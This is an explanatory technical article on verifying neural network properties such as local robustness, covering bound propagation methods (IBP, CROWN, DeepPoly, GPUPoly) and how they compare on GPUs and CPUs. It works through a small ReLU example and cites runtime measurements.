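# Neural network verification on GPUs compared with CPU and SMT-based verifiers

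## What does a neural network verifier prove, and how do the kinds differ?

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every input in a given set. Testing cannot establish this because the set usually contains far too many inputs to try. Proof matters most for safety-critical networks, such as those that read road signs for a car or advise an aircraft on avoiding a collision. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reported that dedicated tools at the time could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Verifiers have since become far more capable and fall roughly into two families. One calculates bounds on the network's values layer by layer, using matrix arithmetic, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do well. The other uses exact solvers that run mostly on ordinary processors (CPUs).

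### The property and the verdict

Researchers verify narrow statements that pair a condition on a neural network's input with a condition on its output. They cannot verify that a network recognizes dogs in general, because nobody can define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a dog. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, notes that someone with such a definition would probably not need the network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the problem as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P describes the allowed inputs and Q describes the acceptable outputs.

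The standard case is local robustness. Suppose a classifier correctly labels an image x0 as c. Changing each pixel by at most some small amount ε gives a box of images around x0. The network is locally robust at x0 if it assigns the label c to every image in that box. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, so Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, append a last layer that subtracts each class's score from the score of c. Robustness then means that none of these differences is negative anywhere in the box.

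Verification then means minimising a function over a box of inputs. A proof doesn't need the exact minimum, only a provable lower bound that is above zero, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues explain in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025). Much of the difference between verifiers is in how much computation they use to find that bound.

A robustness proof covers one box around one image. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that verification usually uses a small region around each item in a dataset because nobody has a mathematical description of all the images a network will receive in use. Checking one classifier can therefore require a great many proofs, so a verifier's throughput (how many problems it solves per second) matters as well as its ability to solve any given problem.

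Other properties concern physical quantities. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and issues one of five advisories. One property in the benchmark requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bollig also lists fairness (an applicant's gender must not change a loan decision) and equivalence (a compressed network must classify as the original does).

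A verifier can return one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that the property holds for every input in the set. "Counterexample" comes with a specific input that violates the property. "Unknown" means that the verifier could not decide. Many tools label the first two UNSAT and SAT because they search for an input that violates the property, and UNSAT means that no such input exists.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such quick test for a claim of proof. When two tools disagree, the rules of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, therefore require the tool that claims a violation to produce a valid counterexample. A correct verdict, whether proof or violation, earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition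 (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### A network small enough to check by hand

A feed-forward network alternates between affine steps and activation functions. In an affine step, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, which for a whole layer can be written as Wx + b. An activation function is then applied to each result. Verification research most often studies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which leaves a positive number unchanged (the neuron is active) and turns a negative number into zero (the neuron is inactive). The bend in the ReLU at zero is what makes verification difficult. Without activations, the network would be a single affine map, and its minimum over a box would be easy to compute by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the result smaller.

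Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1. Its two hidden neurons receive

y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2,

and its output is

z = ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2).

The weights come from an example in Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, with ReLUs added. The goal is to prove that z ≤ 2.5 for every allowed input.

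Over this input set, y1 and y2 both range from −2 to 2, so each neuron is active for some inputs and inactive for others. Such a neuron is called unstable. A neuron whose input keeps one sign over the whole set is stable, and a verifier can replace it with the identity or with zero. Two unstable neurons give four combinations of active and inactive. Each combination corresponds to one of the four triangles formed by the diagonals of the input square, and z is linear within each triangle.

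| Triangle of the square | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | z equals | Largest z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | active | active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| Top | active | inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Bottom | inactive | active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Left | inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum of z is therefore 2, which the network reaches everywhere along the edge x1 = 1, so the property z ≤ 2.5 holds with a margin of 0.5. If the property were z ≤ 1.9, the input (1, 0) would be a counterexample, because both hidden neurons equal 1 at that input and z is 2.

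### Why the problem is hard

The table is a complete proof, and its method works for any ReLU network. A verifier fixes every unstable neuron as active or inactive, solves the linear problem that remains, and repeats this for every combination. With k unstable neurons, there can be 2^k combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons, so if all were unstable there would be about 10^90 combinations. Zhou and colleagues point out that each neuron a verifier can show to be stable halves the worst-case search, so showing that ten are stable divides it by about a thousand.

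Complexity theory gives strong reason to doubt that any shortcut can avoid the enumeration for every network. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds a solution in time polynomial in the problem's size. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

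In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired flaws in both halves of that argument. The original proof that solutions are quick to check relied on guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but it did not rule out that the counterexample might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is active or inactive. A linear program, solvable in polynomial time, then determines whether a matching input exists. The other half translates logical formulas into networks, which requires forcing a real-valued input to act as a true-or-false value. The original component for this failed to exclude intermediate values. The repaired one computes ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

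Their proof also locates the difficulty. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes only polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. Other restrictions help very little. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks only four neurons wide. Nor does the choice of input region offer a way out: Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove hardness for every region that contains an open set, which includes any box with some width in every direction. (Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a counterexample exists. "Does the property hold for all inputs?" is the complementary question, and belongs to the mirror-image class coNP.)

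These results describe the worst case. Practical verifiers depend on reducing the search space. On the ACAS Xu networks, for example, Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which shrank the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

### Soundness, completeness and the two families

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Papers define completeness inconsistently. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete when it returns "true" for every true property, which includes a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none. Such a program is not complete in the sense used here, because failing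 to find a counterexample does not prove the property.

*NLP Verification* (2024) sorts verifiers by their possible outputs. Complete verifiers return true or false, while incomplete ones return true or unknown. This distinction blurs under a time limit of a few minutes, because a complete verifier can run out of time before it reaches an answer.

Bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer, and checks the property against the bounds at the output. It handles a ReLU with a relaxation, which is a simpler set of constraints that contains every true behaviour of the neuron and possibly some false ones. The computation is almost all matrix arithmetic, with no search over cases. Used alone, the method is sound but incomplete, because the extra behaviours admitted at each layer loosen the final bounds. In the small network above, a verifier that could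 prove only z ≤ 3 would have a true bound but would still have to return "unknown" for z ≤ 2.5. The main example of a tool built on this method is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

Exact solvers encode the network without approximation. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a logical search over cases with a procedure for arithmetic constraints. It treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases. Either the input is at most zero and the output is zero, or the input is positive and the output equals it. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) expresses the same choice with a variable that must be 0 or 1, one for each unstable neuron. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, was an early SMT-based verifier, and Marabou is its successor. These methods are complete, and sound in principle, but the number of cases limits how well they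 scale. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes them as having severe scalability problems and being unable to handle large networks.

The kinds of verifier overlap. Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into subproblems, bounds each one, and repeats until all are decided. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats both SMT-based solvers and complete GPU verifiers as instances of branch and bound. A bound-propagation tool becomes complete once it adds such splitting, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that such a tool can bound many subproblems in parallel on a GPU. GPU and CPU verifiers can therefore both be complete. They differ in how they compute each bound, how many subproblems they process at once, and how much they can learn from one subproblem before starting the next.

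### What the hardware is good at

A CPU has anywhere from a few cores to a few hundred in large servers, and each can run its own program. Much of each core's circuitry predicts which instructions the program will run next and keeps recently used data close by. CPUs therefore handle irregular work well, where each step depends on the outcome of the last.

A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic lanes, arranged in groups. All the lanes in a group carry out the same instruction at once on different numbers. Dense matrix multiplication fits this design almost perfectly because it repeats one operation, multiply and add, across large arrays. Branching code fits badly because when lanes in a group need different branches, the group has to run both in turn, with some lanes idle each time.

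A GPU's memory also delivers data much faster than a CPU's main memory, but there is less of it, and copying data between the two is slow. At VNN-COMP 2026, entrants chose among rented machines of equal cost. The CPU-only machine had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, while the two machines with GPUs had 16 GB or 24 GB of GPU memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of one very wide layer, with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, take about 4 GB before a verifier stores any bounds.

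A GPU can bound all four triangles of the small network in one batch, because each requires the same arithmetic with different numbers. A CPU solver handles them one at a time, but what it derives in one triangle may let it skip another.

Tensor processing units (TPUs) are Google's chips for machine learning. Like GPUs, they get their speed from large, regular matrix multiplications, which TPUs perform on a grid of multiply-and-add units. Both do poorly on code that branches unpredictably.

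## Why does bound propagation suit a GPU?

Bound propagation has an interval form and a linear form, both of which consist almost entirely of matrix products. The linear form usually gives tighter bounds and always requires more computation. It also makes much fuller use of a GPU, so its running time increases proportionally less than the amount of arithmetic.

### Intervals through a layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, starting from the input box. Take an affine step y = Wx + b in which each x_j lies between l_j and u_j. A term w·x_j is largest at u_j if the weight w is positive and at l_j if w is negative. Let W⁺ hold the positive entries of W and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

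lower bound of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b,

upper bound of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

This takes four matrix products. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, need only two, because they describe the box by its midpoint c = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. Moving x_j by up to r_j in either direction moves w·x_j by up to |w|·r_j, whatever the sign of w, so

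midpoint of y = Wc + b,

radius of y = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. Both forms give the same interval. The ReLU is simpler still. It never decreases as its input grows, so the output interval runs from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). A whole interval pass costs about as much as evaluating the network twice.

In the small network from the previous section, the input box has midpoint (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). Every entry of |W| is 1, so y1 and y2 both have midpoint 0 and radius 2. Each therefore lies between −2 and 2. After the ReLUs, each value lies between 0 and 2, and adding them gives 0 ≤ z ≤ 4. The true maximum of z is 2, so the upper bound of 4 is valid but too loose to prove z ≤ 2.5.

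The bound becomes too loose at the addition. ReLU(y1) reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and ReLU(y2) reaches 2 only at (1, −1). No input produces both values, but a separate interval for each neuron contains no information about which inputs produce which values. The same thing happens without ReLUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that y1 + y2 equals 2·x1 and so lies between −2 and 2, while adding the intervals gives −4 to 4.

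The excess compounds with depth. If a network applied the same W ten times in a row, with no ReLUs, the intervals would double at every step and reach a radius of 1,024. The true values would stay within 32, because applying W twice doubles the input. Real networks show similar growth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced linear bounds with intervals at some of the hidden layers of competition networks with 256 neurons per layer. The output bounds moved by about 4 to 6 in a four-layer network and by about 750 to 790 in a six-layer one.

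Gowal and colleagues merge the layer of score differences into the network's last affine layer before bounding, instead of bounding each score and subtracting the intervals. This easy change removes the looseness that the last layer would otherwise add, but not the looseness from earlier layers.

IBP remains important mainly because it needs little enough compute to run inside a training loop. A network trained to keep its own interval bounds small adapts until those bounds are fairly tight. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, Gowal and colleagues used IBP training to cut the share of test images without a robustness proof to 67.96%, from 78.22% with earlier training methods that used more elaborate bounds. The final check still used an exact method, a MILP solver. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as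 the core of all recent state-of-the-art training of this kind. For a network trained in the ordinary way, intervals are usually too loose to prove much.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons. This preserves information about how the neuron depends on the inputs, which interval bounds discard. The main versions are CROWN and DeepPoly. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

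Affine steps are already linear, so only the ReLUs need a relaxation. Let v be the input to an unstable neuron, with l ≤ v ≤ u, l negative and u positive. Then

ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l),

ReLU(v) ≥ αv, for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it lies on or below that line between them. The lower line is valid because αv ≤ v when v is positive and αv ≤ 0 when v is negative. Stable neurons need no relaxation. Zhang and colleagues extend the method to smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid by using tangents and chords as the two lines. This takes about 20% more computation than for ReLUs.

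To bound the output from above, the verifier first writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative, because multiplying by a negative number turns a lower bound into an upper one. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs. Those inputs are an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier substitutes Wx + b for them and collects terms. It repeats this process, called back-substitution, layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. For a lower bound, it reverses the choice of lines.

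The last step finds the largest value of a linear function a·x + d over the input box. If the box has midpoint c and radius r, that value is a·c + |a|·r + d, which is the same midpoint-radius formula applied to a single row of weights.

In the small network both hidden neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is v/2 + 1. Both output weights are 1, hence

z ≤ (y1/2 + 1) + (y2/2 + 1) = (y1 + y2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

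The x2 terms cancel, which intervals miss, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. This is still too loose to prove z ≤ 2.5. The remaining gap comes from the upper line. At the input (1, 0), for example, both hidden neurons receive 1, where the line gives 1.5 instead of the true value 1. These two errors of 0.5 account for the whole difference between the bound of 3 and the true value of 2. The slope α does not appear in this calculation, so no choice of α can tighten the bound. A verifier has to split the problem into cases to prove this property.

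### Choosing the lower slope

The lower bound on z does depend on α. Using the same slope for both neurons,

z ≥ αy1 + αy2 = 2αx1 ≥ −2α.

With α = 1 the bound is −2, and with α = 0 it is 0, which is the true minimum. Every α in between also gives a valid bound, and only the tightness varies.

The original version of CROWN, published by Zhang and colleagues, uses a rule of thumb to pick the slope. It sets α = 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the small network, u and |l| are equal, so the rule selects α = 1 and returns −2, the worst bound available. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, made the lower line parallel to the upper one, which here gives α = 1/2 and a bound of −1. Plain intervals had already given the exact answer, 0. Linear bounds are therefore not always tighter than intervals, and a verifier can gain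 by computing both and keeping the better one.

On larger networks, the rule of thumb does better than Fast-Lin. Zhang and colleagues compared the largest perturbation each method could prove harmless, averaged over 100 test images. CROWN, which uses the rule, averaged 19 to 21% higher than Fast-Lin on a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons and 26% higher on one with seven, but took roughly twice as long. Under the rule, each slope is chosen using only the neuron's own interval, even though its effect depends on how its error combines with others on the way to the output.

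*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) dropped the rule and treated the slopes as parameters to optimise, a method now known as α-CROWN. The final bound is differentiable in every α except at isolated kinks, so the verifier can improve it by gradient ascent, using the same automatic differentiation that trains neural networks. In the example, the bound is −2α and its derivative is −2, so each step reduces α until it reaches 0, where the verifier clips it because a negative slope would be invalid.

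Optimisation inside a proof may sound risky, since gradient methods can stop short of the best answer. Here that does no harm to soundness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, note that any α between 0 and 1 yields a valid bound, so stopping early costs only tightness. Xu and colleagues report that bounding this way on a GPU can be one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the corresponding linear program. They also optimise the slopes used to compute l and u for the hidden neurons, which tightens the upper lines as well. (In the small network there is nothing to gain from that, because its hidden intervals are already exact.)

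### A row for every neuron

The two lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, so the verifier needs bounds on every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. Interval arithmetic can compute these with little computation, but the bounds are loose. CROWN and DeepPoly get tighter bounds by treating each hidden neuron as though it were the output and back-substituting from there to the input. They work one layer at a time, because bounding a layer requires the lines for all earlier layers.

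A layer of N neurons thus produces N linear functions, and a verifier can store their coefficients as a matrix with one row per neuron. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, write the substitution through an affine layer as

M^(k−1) = M^k · F^k.

M^k holds the bounds written in terms of the neurons in layer k. F^k holds the weights that express layer k in terms of layer k − 1, so their product expresses the bounds in terms of layer k − 1. At each ReLU layer, the verifier also multiplies every coefficient by the slope of the upper or lower line, depending on the coefficient's sign, and adds the lines' constant terms to a running total. For the upper bound in the small network, the coefficient matrix starts as the row [1 1]. The ReLU step turns it into [½ ½], and multiplying by W gives [1 0], which is the x1 term in the bound x1 +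 2.

For a network of n layers with N neurons each, computing the bounds takes O(n²N³) steps, as both Müller and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues calculate. Tracing the bounds for layer ℓ back to the input takes about ℓ products of N×N matrices, so all n layers together take about n²/2 products. Each product takes N³ multiply-and-add steps when computed in the standard way. Evaluating the network on one input takes only O(nN²) steps.

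Back-substitution resembles the backpropagation used in training because both work from the output towards the input, multiplying by the weights, but Müller and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Backpropagation starts from a single number, the training loss, so for one training example it carries one row of coefficients, and one sweep gives the gradients for every layer. This takes O(nN²) operations, like a forward evaluation. Back-substitution carries N rows and starts a new sweep from every layer. Backpropagation also uses the ReLU's actual slope at one particular input, which is 0 or 1, while back-substitution uses lines that bound the ReLU over the entire input box.

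For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, back-substitution needs 45 full matrix products. The first layer needs none, because its weights already express it in terms of the inputs. The products take 45 billion multiply-and-add steps, or 90 billion for lower and upper bounds together, which is 9,000 times the 10 million needed to evaluate the network once.

Even so, the computation scales polynomially and is manageable without a GPU. Zhang and colleagues ran CROWN on a single CPU core and handled networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute. Part of bound propagation's speed advantage over exact solvers therefore comes from the algorithm, so comparing a GPU verifier with a CPU solver measures the combined effect of algorithm and hardware.

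### Keeping the GPU busy

The procedure above seems full of the branching that slows a GPU down (is this neuron stable? is this coefficient positive?), but a program can replace all of it with arithmetic. Take the upper line's slope. The formula

max(u, 0) / (max(u, 0) − min(l, 0))

gives 1 for an active neuron, 0 for an inactive one and u/(u − l) for an unstable one, so a single expression covers all three cases, with a guard against dividing by zero when l and u are both 0. Similarly, the program can split the coefficient matrix into positive and negative parts, multiply one part by the upper slopes and the other by the lower slopes, and add the results. Every coefficient goes through the same steps whatever its value. The number of steps is also known in advance, since it depends only on the number of layers.

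The rows of the coefficient matrix are independent. Müller and colleagues note that back-substitution only reads data from earlier layers, so it can run for all neurons in a layer at once. A verifier can also process many images together. To check 100 images, it can stack their coefficient matrices into one tall matrix and multiply that by the weights, because the weights are identical for every image and only the slopes and constants differ.

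Stacking matters because the arithmetic units can process data faster than memory can deliver it. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* defines arithmetic intensity as the number of operations performed per byte moved to or from memory. If it is lower than the ratio of the processor's arithmetic speed to its memory speed, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

Suppose a program multiplies B vectors by an N×N weight matrix stored as 32-bit numbers. Each weight occupies 4 bytes and takes part in B multiplications and B additions, so the program performs 2B/4 = B/2 operations per byte of weights. Counting the traffic for reading the B vectors and writing the results as well, the intensity is

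BN / (2(N + 2B)),

which is close to B/2 as long as B is much smaller than N.

NVIDIA's data sheet for the A10, a data-centre GPU with 24 GB of memory, lists 31.2 trillion 32-bit operations per second and a memory speed of 600 billion bytes per second. That is 52 operations per byte, so B must exceed about 104 before arithmetic becomes the limit. The table gives the formula's results for this GPU. In its back-substitution rows, B is the number of rows in the coefficient matrix.

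| Computation | N | B | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval pass, one input | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Interval pass, 512 inputs together | 1,000 | 512 | 126 | 100% |
| Back-substitution for a whole layer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 167 | 100% |
| Back-substitution, small network | 50 | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| The same, 1,000 subproblems together | 50 | 50,000 | 12.5 | 24% |

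An interval pass on one input multiplies the weight matrix W by one midpoint vector and |W| by one radius vector. For a layer with a million weights, the GPU fetches every weight, uses it once, and leaves about 99% of its capacity idle. Running the pass on hundreds of inputs together, as in training, fixes this because each fetched weight is reused across the inputs. Back-substitution on a wide layer doesn't need this batching, because a single problem already has a row for every neuron and each weight is reused across those rows.

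Narrow networks suit a GPU less well. The last two rows of the table use layers of 50 neurons, the width of the ACAS Xu networks. The intensity can't exceed N/4, or 12.5 here, however many subproblems the verifier stacks, because the program must read and write the coefficients at each layer. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since they assume all data comes from main GPU memory, and small matrices may fit in the faster memory on the chip.

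A GPU needs enough separate pieces of work to fill its lanes, as well as high arithmetic intensity. NVIDIA gives the example of a single thread (one sequence of instructions) that reads 16 bytes and performs 16,000 operations on them. Its intensity is 1,000 operations per byte, but it leaves nearly all of the GPU idle. When a network is small, the main reason to batch subproblems is to create enough parallel work. A 50×50 coefficient matrix has only 2,500 entries to compute at each step, while a thousand stacked subproblems have 2.5 million.

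The threshold also depends on the number format. NVIDIA's data sheet for the larger A100 implies a threshold of about 12.5 operations per byte on the 40 GB model for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and about 100 for TF32, a faster format that keeps fewer digits. TF32's coarser rounding matters for a verifier because its results are supposed to be proofs.

We can also use these numbers to estimate how long linear bounds take to compute. In the network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the weights take up 40 MB, and the A10 needs at least 67 microseconds to read them for one evaluation. Back-substitution for both bounds takes 180 billion operations (counting multiplications and additions separately), or about 6 milliseconds at peak speed. Real programs reach neither limit, but by these estimates back-substitution takes only about 90 times as long as one evaluation, even though it requires 9,000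 times as much arithmetic.

Memory becomes the limit before arithmetic speed does. The coefficient matrix between two layers of 1,000 neurons takes 4 MB, but between two layers of 100,000 neurons it would take 40 GB, which is more memory than the A10 has.

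## How are linear bounds made to run fast and fit in GPU memory?

Image classifiers can have layers of 100,000 neurons. The coefficient matrix between two such layers takes up 40 GB, which is too much for a GPU with 16 or 24 GB of memory, and a verifier needs one matrix for the lower bounds and another for the upper bounds. The verifier can leave out most of the entries, though. In a convolutional network the great majority are usually zero, and many of the others belong to neurons that don't need tighter bounds.

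GPUPoly, the verifier that Müller and colleagues published in 2021, exploits both facts. It computes DeepPoly's bounds on a GPU, and it handled a network with 967,000 neurons in 34 layers using 16 GB of memory.

### Storing only the coefficients that can matter

In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. A convolutional layer arranges its neurons in a grid, with several neurons (called channels) at each position. Each neuron takes input only from a small window of the previous grid, so when the verifier writes the neuron in terms of the previous layer, all coefficients outside the window are zero.

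The window widens as back-substitution moves towards the input. Müller and colleagues use the term "dependence set" for the neurons that can appear in a bound after a given number of steps. Its width W starts at 1, for the neuron itself. A step back through a layer with filter width f and stride s changes W to

(W − 1)·s + f.

The stride s is the distance between the windows of neighbouring neurons, so the first and last of W neighbouring windows start (W − 1)·s positions apart. The last window covers f positions.

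In the paper's example, the first step back goes through a filter of width 3 and the second through a filter of width 2, both with stride 1. The region the bound covers therefore has width (1 − 1)·1 + 3 = 3 after one step and (3 − 1)·1 + 2 = 4 after two. With two channels, the bound has 3×3×2 = 18 coefficients after the first step and 4×4×2 = 32 after the second. The full layers have 50 and 72 neurons, so the saving is modest in a network this small.

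It is much larger in a wide network. Suppose every layer has 32×32 positions and 100 channels, or 102,400 neurons, and every filter has width 3 and stride 1. The table gives the memory for one coefficient matrix that bounds a whole layer.

| Steps back | Window width | Coefficients per neuron | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 900 | 0.4 GB |
| 2 | 5 | 2,500 | 1.0 GB |
| 5 | 11 | 12,100 | 5.0 GB |
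| 10 | 21 | 44,100 | 18 GB |
| 16 | 32 (the whole layer) | 102,400 | 42 GB |

After ten steps the matrix takes more than 40% of the memory of a full one, and by the sixteenth step it saves no memory. The method therefore helps most when bounds are back-substituted through only a few layers. It doesn't help when back-substitution starts from a fully connected layer, because every row then includes the whole previous layer from the first step.

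The layout of the coefficients matters as much as their number. The CPU version of DeepPoly also skips zeros, but it stores a neuron's index next to each coefficient, which would make GPU threads fetch scattered data. GPUPoly stores no indices. It gives all the blocks for a layer the same dimensions and finds where each block starts by multiplying the neuron's position by the strides along the path back to the earlier layer. It can then pack the blocks into a dense array and process them almost like an ordinary matrix product. The GPU handles all rows and all channels of the earlier layer in parallel and loops over the positions in the window one at a time.

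Residual networks need an extra step because the data splits into two branches whose outputs are later added together. GPUPoly back-substitutes through each branch separately, then adds the two coefficients for each neuron at the point where the branches split. The branches can produce blocks of different sizes, so GPUPoly has to align them before adding.

### Dropping neurons that need no more work

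Stable neurons need no relaxation, so once a verifier has shown that a neuron is stable, further back-substitution gains no precision for it. Müller and colleagues therefore stop back-substitution early for such neurons.

Suppose the small network had a second hidden layer, with one neuron that receives z + 1 and another that receives z − 3.5, where z is still ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2). Intervals give 0 ≤ z ≤ 4, so the first neuron's input lies between 1 and 5 and the neuron is always active. Back-substitution would lower the 5 to 4, but the ReLU leaves the value unchanged either way, so GPUPoly skips back-substitution for this neuron. The second neuron's input lies between −3.5 and 0.5, so the neuron is unstable. Back-substitution gives z ≤ 3, which lowers the input's upper bound to −0.5, so the neuron is always inactive and outputs 0.

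GPUPoly starts with an interval pass over the network and back-substitutes only the neurons that remain unstable. After any back-substitution step, it can insert the current layer's known intervals into each linear function to get a valid bound. It does this regularly and removes the row of every neuron that has become stable, so in a deep network it can often stop before it reaches the input. When a layer is finished, another interval pass updates the layers after it. Müller and colleagues argue that the final result is the same as with full back-substitution.

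On a GPU, thousands of threads remove finished rows at the same time. Each thread handles one row and, if the row is kept, must copy it to a place in the new matrix that no other thread will use. GPUPoly assigns these places with a parallel prefix sum. Suppose that only the second of four rows is finished. The threads record 1 for a row to keep and 0 for a row to drop, which gives 1, 0, 1, 1. The prefix sum gives each thread the total of the entries before its own: 0, 1, 1, 2. The three remaining rows therefore move to places 0, 1 and 2. The number of rounds needed to compute these sums grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows, so 100,000 rows take about 17 rounds. The threads also store each row's original number, so that the finished bounds go to the right neurons.

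If the remaining rows still do not fit in memory, GPUPoly processes them in chunks. This doesn't affect the bounds, because the rows are independent. A row with 100,000 coefficients takes 0.4 MB, so a chunk of 1,000 rows takes 0.4 GB and still gives the GPU plenty of parallel work. (GPUPoly actually needs twice this much, because it stores every coefficient as an interval to account for rounding errors.)

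### How much faster than a CPU?

Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with the parallel CPU version of DeepPoly on 500 test images for each of six networks. GPUPoly ran on an NVIDIA V100 GPU, and DeepPoly on a 14-core Intel Xeon processor. On each network, the two programs proved the same number of images robust. The table gives their median times per image and the ratios of those times. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and DiffAI is a training method that makes networks easier to verify.

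| Network | Training | DeepPoly (CPU) | GPUPoly (GPU) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | ordinary | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms | 920 |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | ordinary | 271 s | 266 ms | 1,000 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | DiffAI | 12 s | 0.537 ms | 22,000 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 500 | ordinary | 15 s | 8.04 ms | 1,900 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | DiffAI | 38 s | 0.730 ms | 52,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms | 68,000 |

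For networks with ordinary training, the paper's text gives a speedup of up to 250 times, and at least 190 times overall, but the times in its table imply 920 to 1,900 times. The maximum speedup, 68,000 times, is the same in both. The lower figures are therefore safer to quote for ordinary networks.

The largest ratios reflect both the hardware and stopping early, which the CPU version did not do. DiffAI training leaves few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly can skip most of the back-substitution. In the same paper, GPUPoly took a median of 4.03 ms per image on a residual network with 311,000 neurons after DiffAI training. With the same hardware and program, it took 11.7 s on the same architecture trained against attacks, about 2,900 times as long, even though the perturbations were much smaller. GPUPoly's best-known figure, 34.5 ms for the network with 967,000 neurons, also comes from a DiffAI-trained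 network.

Median runtimes also don't show how long the slow cases take. On networks trained to be provably robust, GPUPoly finishes most images very quickly, but it can take orders of magnitude longer when it cannot stop early. A few slow images can dominate the average, which determines the total time for a test set.

The fully connected MNIST network gives a cleaner comparison, since it has no convolutions and was not trained to make verification easier, but the ratio still reflects differences in software as well as hardware. Full back-substitution through six layers of 500 neurons to 784 inputs takes about 9 billion operations for both bounds, so given its runtime, DeepPoly performed about 1 billion useful operations per second. It ran on 14 cores at 2.6 GHz, which together provide 36 billion clock cycles per second, or roughly 30 cycles for each useful operation. Safe rounding adds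 some work that this estimate leaves out, but a well-tuned matrix product on a CPU performs several operations per cycle. A better CPU program could probably have closed much of the gap. Müller and colleagues did not test their own algorithm on a CPU, so we can't tell from their results how much of the speedup came from the GPU.

### A library for almost any network

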